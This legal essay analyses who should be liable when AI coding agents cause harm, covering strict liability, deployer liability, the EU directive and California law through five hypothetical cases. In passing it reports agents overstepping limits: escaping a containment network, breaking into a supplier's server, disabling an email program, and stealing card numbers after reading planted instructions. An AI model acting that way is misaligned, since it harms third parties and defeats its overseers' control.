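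In case 5, the former partner has to base the claim on the developer's decision to publish the model, since the developer could not supervise the copy afterwards. If the developer's tests showed that the model was dangerously good at hacking and that anyone could cheaply remove its refusals, a court might find that releasing it was unreasonable. The former partner would still have difficulty winning on that basis, because ordinary phone spyware was easy to obtain long before the model existed.

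## The view that developers should pay whether or not they were careless

A developer can take every reasonable precaution and still supply an agent that wrecks a stranger's computer. If liability depends on negligence, the stranger bears the loss. On this view the developer should pay, because it took the risk for profit and the stranger never agreed to that risk. The developer would be treated like the keeper of a tiger, who should pay for the harm it does even if the cage was well locked.

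Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made the fullest case for applying strict liability to AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that negligence law examines too little of what a defendant did. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. A company that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability if someone got past the model's refusals and used it to run a huge scam, even if the company's engineers had expected the refusals to fail. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the consequences of releasing the model at all.

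Weil may underestimate negligence law, since a court could apply Learned Hand's formula to the decision to release a model. But the claimant would need evidence held mostly by the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this an impossible burden in the summary of its model legislation. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives an example of how little outsiders can see. An Anthropic agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and the company seems to have found out only when it searched old logs months later.

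Developers also know more than anyone else about what their models can do. Weil thinks they can choose precautions better than a regulator could, and will do so if they have to pay for every failure. Courts would not have to judge whether the engineering was careful enough.

Another argument is that developers can absorb losses better than victims can. After a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a Californian waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while one injured person may be ruined. A dental practice hit by malware is in a similar position to the waitress. Spreading the cost makes lawful users pay for harm done by criminals, which is the main objection of those who would hold suppliers liable only when they knowingly help. Weil replies that if an agent is worth more than the harm it causes,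 its customers should be willing to pay a price that includes the harm.

### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability is one of two established forms of strict liability in American courts that might apply. It makes a commercial seller pay for physical harm caused by a defective product, and in most states bystanders can sue as well as buyers. A claimant has to show that the agent is a product and that it was defective.

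The *Restatement* defines a product as a tangible thing, but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, though it said that software might be a product. In *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, the judge let product claims about the app's design proceed, but not those about the ideas in its replies.

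A coding agent is easier to classify as a product than an encyclopedia is, because it runs commands as well as supplying text. The developer has a stronger argument that the agent is not a product if it only displayed code that the user then copied and ran. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, thinks existing product and consumer law can already address much of the problem, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

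### Whether obeying a criminal is a defect

The agent in case 1 produced the ransomware the extortionist asked for, so it is not obvious what was wrong with the agent. Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective.

The consumer-expectation test asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Many people would expect an agent to refuse a plain request for ransomware, but few know how well it should resist someone who lies about his purpose for an hour. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that juries should use this test only where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, which probably rules it out in the second case.

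The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. In many states the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design. Gun makers have usually won under both tests. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court held that a handgun is not defective just because it fires when a robber pulls the trigger. The court did create a special form of strict liability for makers of cheap, short-barrelled handguns, but the state legislature abolished it three years later.

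Weil answers the comparison with guns by pointing out that nobody can make a handgun that works for self-defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers do build safeguards against misuse. A claimant could therefore cite, as the alternative design, a rival agent that refuses the same request. The developer would reply that the rival also refuses requests from honest penetration testers. An agent that carries out a criminal's request seems to be defective only if a practical design would have blocked that request while still working for people like the consultant in case 2.

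Asking whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks is close to asking whether the safeguards were reasonable, so this supposedly strict rule keeps much of negligence law. But in California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps a good deal when the victim cannot find out what happened inside the company.

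### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, a company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even if its crew was careful and nothing it used was defective. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes the same treatment for advanced AI, perhaps with the hosting provider and the model's user jointly liable. The current *Restatement* applies the rule to an activity that is not in common use and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Many states still follow an older version, which also considers how great the harm could be, whether the place is suitable, and whether the activity's value outweighs its dangers.

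A foreseeable and significant risk is the easiest condition to meet for the most capable agents, given AISI's tests and OpenAI's own "Critical" rating.

The requirement of physical harm is much harder to meet. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and damaged property, not stolen data or lost money. It would therefore cover malware that shuts down a hospital's ventilators but not malware that empties a bank account. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, beginning with attacks that also have physical effects.

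The risk must also remain despite reasonable care. Porcaro argues that it does, because safeguards on a system that accepts any text as input will always be imperfect. AISI's simulations give him some support, since a few attacks continued even under clear limits. He is less convincing when he calls the Hugging Face break-in a perfect example, because ordinary care, such as closing off the agents' route to the internet, might have prevented it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a toxic chemical leak from a railway car near Chicago, because care would have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to deal with it.

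Programmers everywhere use coding agents, so supplying them looks like an activity in common use. Advocates of strict liability can answer that only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The *Restatement*'s commentary weakens that answer, because it treats supplying electricity as common even though one company may do it for a whole town.

Of the older conditions, the unsuitability of the place matters little on the internet, where there is no remote site that would make the activity safer. The value of the activity matters more. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that the case for strict liability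 often rests on faulty analogies. Dynamite is dangerous whenever it is used, whereas the same agent can be used to repair a web shop or to attack one.

If a court accepted the comparison, the developer might be liable even if a criminal was involved. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken. Alaska's Supreme Court held the store's operators strictly liable in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), because the risk of such an explosion was what made storing explosives dangerous.

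State legislatures could adopt strict liability without waiting for the courts. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers) describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, whose standard comes close to strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cover only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so the dental practice could not recover under it. At the federal level, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt current law covers rogue agents. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

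### Punitive damages for near misses

Having to pay for actual harm does little to deter a company from risking a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages when an agent does modest harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face break-in may qualify. Porcaro notes that the data first reported stolen was fairly harmless, mostly answers to a test, but that agents with the same access could have taken something far more valuable.

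American constitutional law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal, which needs punitive awards based on a catastrophe that never happened. Such awards could be thousands of times larger than the victim's loss. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and it does not let juries punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The judge in WhatsApp's case against NSO cut the punitive award to about nine times the compensation. Weil also admits that his proposal works only if small incidents are much more frequent than catastrophes.

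### The European Union's new directive

European law has already moved further toward this view with Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the product liability rules of 1985. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to *Liability for defective products*, a European Parliament summary of the law. A model on sale in Europe by then stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

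The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, which settles a long dispute. AI developers count as manufacturers, and so does a business that puts its own name on someone else's agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns companies that resell agents about this rule. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer. Contracts cannot exclude this liability, and member states cannot cap it.

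The directive excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". A developer might argue that an agent that only displays ransomware code has supplied information. The claimant would answer that the defective product is the agent, not the text it produced.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product with an unsafe design is still defective if it carries warnings. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Such behaviour is easy to find. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email program, and nobody had verified that the secret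 was gone. These agents had unrestricted access to their machines, which a cautious business would not give them.

Case 1 is again the difficult one, because the preamble describes foreseeable use as including "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and extortion is not lawful. A court might conclude that the public is not entitled to expect protection from a criminal customer. But a court must also consider circumstances other than foreseeable use, including the safeguards that other EU laws require.

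### How a claim would work

Suppose an agent with a lawful task releases a program that spreads to other computers and encrypts their files. One of these computers holds twenty years of a teacher's family photographs, and another is an engineering firm's server.

The teacher sues the developer. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, such as the agent's logs and safety test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer refuses, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The developer can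 try to rebut each presumption.

If she wins, she can recover the cost of restoring the photographs, but she gets nothing for them if she had a free backup. If they are permanently lost, their sentimental value is a non-material loss, and whether she can recover it depends on national law. If she also kept tutoring invoices on the same computer, the directive does not cover them, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

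The engineering firm cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. Even a natural person could not claim for lost income from a server outage alone. The firm has to rely on contract or negligence law, even if it lost a hundred times as much as the teacher. Most malware that makes the news hits companies, so the directive matters less here than its reputation suggests.

### Third parties, open-source software and unknown risks

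A defendant cannot reduce its liability to the victim by blaming a criminal who exploited a defect. The preamble gives the example of someone using a security vulnerability in the product. A defendant whose product was defective therefore cannot argue that a stranger's crime broke the chain of causation. The victim's own carelessness, such as ignoring a security update, can still reduce the award.

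Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research is probably exempt, though lawyers may dispute whether a model with public parameters and secret training data is open source. A company that gives its model away to attract paying customers may well be acting commercially, because the directive covers products that are free of charge. Anyone who substantially modifies a model and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer.

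Manufacturers also have a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew, and it applies for as long as the company controls the product. Researchers have published so much about prompt injection and agents exceeding their tasks that developers could hardly call either undiscoverable. The defence might succeed for a new kind of misbehaviour, although member states can abolish it for particular types of product. When it succeeds, the victim again bears a loss that the developer could not have prevented, which is the outcome Weil wants to avoid.

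### National laws and the withdrawn directive

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that public consultation on its bill ended on 12 November and that the government had not sent it to parliament by 4 December. The delay matters because a victim generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret the old statute as broadly as its wording allows, and a victim who still lost might try to claim against the state.

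In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove without introducing strict liability. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the fault had caused the harm. Businesses could have used it as well as individuals, so it might have helped the engineering firm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law.

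The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, is already a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development. Testing is a gap because a model that a company is trying out on its own computers in California has not been sold or put to use in Europe. Jahangir (2026) raises the same issue with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

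### The effect on lawful security work

A developer that pays for every misuse has a strong reason to refuse anything that looks like hacking. Weil answers that strict liability deters only those uses whose risks rival their benefits, but this assumes that the developer collects the benefits, and with security work it mostly doesn't. A bank's penetration test protects thousands of depositors who pay the developer nothing, but if the same program helped a thief, the developer could have to compensate all of his victims.

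Developers could charge security customers more or limit access to vetted firms, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Students and volunteers who look for flaws in open-source software would probably lose access first. Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The latter is plausible if a developer would rather run security tests itself than be liable for what buyers do with its tool.

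This objection is weaker when nobody asked for a break-in. Making developers pay for break-ins like the one in case 3 gives them no reason to turn away penetration testers.

### The five cases

In case 1, a consistent advocate of this view would make the developer compensate the dental practice, even if the developer's safeguards were excellent. The developer could then try to recover the money from the extortionist, if anyone finds him. Current law offers the practice much less. An American court would probably ask whether a better-designed agent would have refused the extortionist's request. In Europe, the practice could not claim if it is a company, and even a dentist who owned it personally could not claim for files used in her work.

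The developer should probably pay nothing in case 2, because the agent did what a legitimate customer wanted and the resulting program was not defective. The Alaskan explosives case would suggest holding the consultant liable, because she kept the program that the former colleague took. But a password tester is far less dangerous than a store of dynamite, and strict liability for keeping such a program would make her profession nearly impossible.

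This view is most persuasive in Case 3. The developer made an agent that broke into a supplier's server on its own initiative, and the supplier should not have to trace the break-in to a careless decision. The European directive would still give the supplier nothing if the supplier is a company, and American product law may treat a copied file as a purely financial loss.

Under this view, the developer in case 4 would pay for the harm caused by the theft of the card numbers, even though an outsider planned it. Under the directive, a third party's involvement does not excuse the developer, but stolen data and money are not covered, so the retailer's customers would need another legal basis for their claims.

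Advocates disagree most about case 5. Weil thinks the developer of an open-weight model could plausibly be liable for harm done with a modified copy. The European directive would exempt a model published outside commercial activity. If a company had published the model commercially, the former partner could claim for psychological harm that a doctor had certified, but would first have to prove that the model was defective because its owner could remove its refusals.

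## The view that the business running the agent should pay

The online retailer in case 4 decided that an agent should read bug reports from strangers, and let it run new code where it could access customers' card numbers. The developer made neither choice and may not have known about them. People who think the deployer should pay start from this difference. A developer can make an agent less likely to misbehave in general, but the deployer decides how much damage it could do in a particular place, because the deployer sets the task, grants the permissions, supplies the passwords and keys, and decides how closely anyone watches.

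The retailer also keeps the money it saves by not employing a programmer. If a human programmer had carelessly leaked the card numbers, the retailer would have had to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that holding companies to the same standard for software as for staff would give them less reason to replace staff with software. Making the retailer liable is also more practical for victims, because shoppers know which shop they bought from but rarely know whose model it uses.

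### Employees, contractors and tools

Under the rule in OpenCasebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. A pizza shop pays when its driver runs a red light on the way to a customer, but not when he borrows the van for a weekend trip, which lawyers call a "frolic", and hits someone. The shop is also generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, such as a plumber fixing its sink. The main difference is that a business can control how an employee does the work but usually tells a contractor only what result it wants.

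Writers disagree about whether a deployer has that kind of control over a coding agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a deployer probably does if it can configure, constrain and shut down the agent. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) finds employer liability an awkward fit, because an agent's behaviour may be unforeseeable and reflect neither company policy nor any employee's intention. The first position seems closer to existing law, under which employers regularly pay for conduct they neither wanted nor predicted because they had the right to direct the work.

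Yao reaches the opposite result by comparing many agents to contractors. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had specified only the result, so Yao would look first to whoever built or supplied an agent that could make such a commitment without asking. If an agent abandons its task, Yao treats this as a frolic, which frees the user from liability and leaves the developer strictly liable for a defective design. That would probably cover case 4, where the agent stopped repairing a website and began stealing card numbers. But the retailer had much more control than the man seeking a speaking slot, because it decided every day what its agent could read and access.

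A more basic difficulty is that an employer's liability for an employee's carelessness depends on the employee being liable too. A program owes nobody a duty of care, so in law it cannot be careless. A court could instead ask whether a person who behaved as the agent did would have been careless. In case 4 the answer is clearly yes, since no competent programmer would obey a bug report that told him to send card numbers to a stranger. But this test would be new to American courts.

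The word "agent" adds to the confusion, because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning and picks a $150 courier although the post costs $75. He probably had authority to do so, because he could reasonably believe that his boss would approve, and the boss would have to repay him. Agency law assumes that the agent consents, forms reasonable beliefs and wants to avoid being sued. Software does none of these things, and Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply the law of human agents to it directly.

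DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* treats a computer program as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The user therefore cannot disown a malfunction as a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's departure from the employer's business. The retailer loses that excuse, but victims may also find it harder to recover damages, because a machine's owner is not automatically liable for all the harm it does and usually pays only if he was careless with it.

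Carelessness by the business may be a sounder basis for this view. A principal is liable for choosing or supervising an agent badly. OpenCasebook gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver knowing that he drives blindfolded. A court can apply the same idea, without any legal fiction about software, to a retailer that lets an agent read strangers' messages and handle card numbers at the same time.

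It may also be unclear who the principal is. Lior proposed extending employer liability to AI by analogy and discussed the problem of several principals (*AI Entities as AI Agents*, 2020). In case 4, the retailer sets the task, while the developer writes the standing instructions and may run the model on its own servers.

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, avoids the problem by treating the company rather than its program as the agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the federal employment discrimination agency supported this argument. The theory fits the law better, because Workday can consent and owe duties. But it is a theory for holding the supplier liable under discrimination law, and does little to make the supplier's customers pay for a hack.

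### California's ban on blaming the machine

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such an argument, but California still banned it through AB 316. The final vote in the state Assembly was 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

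The law is now California Civil Code section 1714.46, which has three parts. Coding agents clearly meet the definition of artificial intelligence in subdivision (a), which covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that affect physical or virtual surroundings.

Subdivision (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The retailer in case 4 therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent, not the company, wrote and ran the program that stole the card numbers.

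Subdivision (c) still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. The retailer could try to show that the outsider would have got the card numbers another way, or that nobody could have expected this kind of attack. Defendants can also offer evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault, so the retailer may blame the outsider or the developer. It probably cannot ask a jury to assign a share of the fault to the agent, which is not a legal person.

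The legislature added subdivision (c) late. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, says the Senate's amendments ended the opposition.

In the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), staff wrote that the bill seeks to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but subdivision (c) of the amended bill expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Arguing that the agent acted by itself is different from arguing that nobody could have known it would do so, but a good lawyer can make the first argument sound much like the second. Judges will have to decide how much of the banned defence defendants can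 still use by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability.

Section 1714.46 creates no new liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) rejects TechNet's complaint that the bill would impose strict liability, because it "does not alter the basis for liability". Claimants must still prove every element of their case. The legislature's staff gave the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for driverless cars. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. She wins by proving that the design or testing was careless, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that the software decided to accelerate. If the company had tested the software properly, section 1714.46 would not help her. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on similar reasoning, and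 the state's Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

The law is harder on deployers than its neutral wording suggests. Hancock (2026), in *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, notes that a deployer loses the defence even if it could see little of how the model works. He advises businesses to keep records of testing and supervision and to check what their AI suppliers promise in their contracts.

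### What the terms of service provide

Those contracts usually favour the supplier. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 documents governing nine coding assistants, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub, Cursor and Replit. He started from a published survey of 90 tools and kept those whose terms were publicly available. Two researchers independently classified clauses in the February 2026 versions on ownership, responsibility and liability, data, and the use of automation, then discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

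Suppliers' terms generally give customers whatever rights the supplier has in the output, and make customers responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. GitHub makes the user fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Anthropic's terms cover "Actions", such as manipulating software, as well as text, and make the customer bear all the risk of using them. Treude observes that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user wanted, however much it did on its own. He thinks this made sense when a person reviewed each suggestion, but is less sure that it does now.

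Several suppliers also require customers to give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Replit's customers must cover any loss it suffers from their use of its platform. Cursor's indemnity covers unauthorised use, breaches of law and material the customer submits, while JetBrains' covers claims over both inputs and outputs. Anthropic instead caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that output infringes intellectual property, unless they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This would not help a retailer whose agent stole card numbers.

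Treude found that suppliers differ on acceptable use, but he gives few details. He says the usage rules leave enforcement entirely to customers, with no technical means of enforcing them. This overstates the problem, since developers also train models to refuse requests and can close accounts. But a clause forbidding malware is little use when the customer never asked for any. The sample also used Anthropic's consumer terms, and a large retailer could probably negotiate better ones.

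These clauses do not bind outside victims, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The shoppers in case 4 never accepted the developer's terms, so the $100 cap does not limit their claims against the developer. They may have accepted the retailer's terms, which could limit what they recover from the retailer, but their banks and the supplier in case 3 did not. An indemnity determines who bears the cost after the victim has been paid. Nguyen and colleagues therefore regard the split between developer and deployer as mostly a matter of contract. That works well if both can pay, but less well if a small shop has agreed to indemnify one of the world's largest companies.

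### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose the theft in case 4 costs shoppers and their banks $10 million, and a court allows the claim even though the loss is purely financial. The court assigns 50% of the fault to the outsider who planted the instructions and cannot be traced, 30% to the retailer, and 20% to the developer, which did too little to make its agent resist such instructions.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the retailer pays $3 million, the developer pays $2 million, and the victims do not recover the outsider's $5 million share.

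Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $10 million from either company. If they collect from the retailer, it can claim a contribution from the developer. Nguyen and colleagues show from a range of cases and statutes that courts that divide up a missing party's share usually do so in proportion to the fault of the remaining parties. The ratio of the retailer's fault to the developer's is three to two, so the retailer takes on $3 million of the outsider's share and the developer $2 million. In total, the retailer pays $6 million and the developer $4 million.

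Suppose the retailer had agreed to indemnify the developer for all claims arising from the retailer's use of the agent. The developer would then pass its part of the bill back to the retailer, and the victims' position would not change.

| Rule | Retailer pays | Developer pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability | $6 million | $4 million | nothing |
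| Several liability, with indemnity | $5 million | nothing | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability, with indemnity | $10 million | nothing | nothing |

The last row assumes that the retailer has $10 million. If it has only $4 million, perhaps because its insurance excludes losses caused by AI, the victims can collect the other $6 million from the developer, and the retailer's promise to indemnify the developer is then worthless. Courts also tend to read an indemnity narrowly if it would cover the developer's own carelessness. If a liability cap extends to claims for contribution, the retailer may recover almost nothing of the developer's $4 million share.

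American states differ on when to impose joint liability. Some impose it only on a defendant with more than about half the fault, which neither company has here. California applies it to financial losses but not to pain and suffering, so the victims there could collect those losses in full. The *Restatement* would also make a business that failed to guard against a particular crime jointly liable for the criminal's share.

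Employer liability can push a defendant's share of fault over a state's threshold for joint liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court added the two together, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. If a court treated a coding agent as an employee, any blame jurors placed on the agent would count toward the deployer's share in the same way.

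Without a rule that the business running the agent must pay, it is hard to predict who will bear the blame that people place on the AI. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases of accidental harm, including one in which an AI system deleted business files. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 put some blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that software cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Three participants had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company supplying the AI, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%.

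In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this shift was only participants scaling up their earlier percentages, and after the researchers allowed for that, the number fell to 26 of 95. The researchers recommend joint liability for careless suppliers and users of AI, so that a victim does not lose money when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay. Joint liability would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim. Participants did not seem to invent fault by a rich company because of the rule, since very few changed their findings after learning how it worked. They decided alone, online and without hearing witnesses, and none of the cases involved hacking, so the percentages are a weak guide to a real trial.

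### Whether a deployer can control a model it cannot inspect

Deployers object that they would be paying for someone else's engineering. The retailer cannot examine the model's parameters, retrain it or find out why it obeyed one planted instruction and ignored another. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* raises a similar concern about users who run generated code with security flaws they could not reasonably have detected. If the retailer pays for everything, the developer has less reason to fix the model, even though one improvement to it could protect thousands of deployers.

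Supporters of this view reply that a business can contain an agent without understanding it. The retailer could have had the agent work on a copy of the website with invented customer data, blocked connections to unfamiliar addresses, and had a programmer read each change before it went live. Many of these controls already exist. Besides approval prompts, Yao points to the isolated environment and network controls in OpenAI's Codex. Desai and Riedl argue that such technical limits can restrain software more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains an employee, because software has little ability to bypass them.

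The reply is convincing when the agent had access it did not need, but weaker when the job requires that access, as when an agent repairs the payment page itself. The reply also depends on containment working. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a network that OpenAI had built to contain them, and we can hardly expect a small shop to build a better one. The Hawley–Murphy bill partly reflects this difference by setting a stricter standard for developers than for operators.

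The fairest version of this view makes deployers pay for harm that results from the access they gave the agent and how they supervised it, and lets them recover from the developer when a flaw in the model caused the harm. Standard terms of service now prevent much of that recovery, so a legislature that adopted this view would also have to decide whether to limit those terms.

### The five cases

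This view does little to help the dental practice in case 1. If the extortionist subscribed directly to the developer's service, no separate business was running the agent for him. If he used his employer's account, he was acting on a private grudge and outside the scope of his job, although the employer might be liable if it ignored warnings about him.

In case 2, the security consultant ran the agent herself, for a client who had agreed to the test. She owes the hospital nothing for running it. The hospital could at most argue that she stored the program carelessly, but that claim would be weak because the program is an ordinary password tester.

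Case 3 best supports this view. The software company told the agent to make the update work and benefited from the result. If an employee had bypassed the supplier's password to finish the job, the company would probably have been liable, because the employee was doing its work, even if badly. Advocates want the company to be equally liable when an agent does this. Under current law, the supplier would still have to prove carelessness and a kind of loss that the law compensates.

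The retailer in case 4 should pay the victims first, because it gave a program that reads strangers' messages access to card numbers. The retailer should then be able to recover part of the money from a developer that neglected a well-known weakness, unless the retailer waived that right by contract.

In case 5 the man who spied on his former partner was running the model himself, so she has a claim only against him. The result would differ if a business had hosted the altered model and sold access to it. That business would be the deployer, and it would have known that the model refused nothing.

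## The view that safety rules and insurance should limit or replace lawsuits

California and the nonprofit LASST may wait years for rulings in their cases against OpenAI, and neither ruling would bind a court in Texas. Results also vary by state, particularly for purely financial losses. Some people conclude that legislators should set developers' duties in advance and shield firms that meet them from some or all lawsuits, which is known as a safe harbour. Others would keep the lawsuits but cap developers' liability and require them to buy insurance so that victims get paid.

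Safety rules can address a danger before it hurts anyone. An inspector could tell a developer to close a gap in its test network, whereas a claim for damages needs a victim. Rules would also give companies some certainty, because a jury that already knows how an attack happened may overestimate how obvious the missing precaution was. In negligence cases, however, courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. A legislature that wants compliance to prevent liability has to write that into the statute.

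### What California proposed and what it enacted

California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered AI developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for safety certification. Under the 2025 text, the Attorney General would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each certifier would have needed a plan for reducing risks, including cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by models, and could have withdrawn a certificate from a model that fell short. Developers of certified models would have been protected from claims for personal injury and property damage.

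Accounts of the bill differ on how strong that protection was. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis, calls it civil immunity. The law firm Pillsbury describes a defence that a developer could use unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. Under a version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certified developer was only presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the victim could try to prove otherwise. The difference could decide a case if, for example, the developer's engineers had known for months that their agent would write ransomware for anyone who claimed to be a teacher. That evidence would not help the dental practice under full immunity, but the practice might win with it under a presumption.

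The bill became law on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The official summary of the final text mentions no protection from lawsuits. California has therefore adopted independent assessments without giving developers legal protection for passing them. A developer could still show a jury a good assessment as evidence of care. By July 2026, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

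### Proposals in Congress and Illinois

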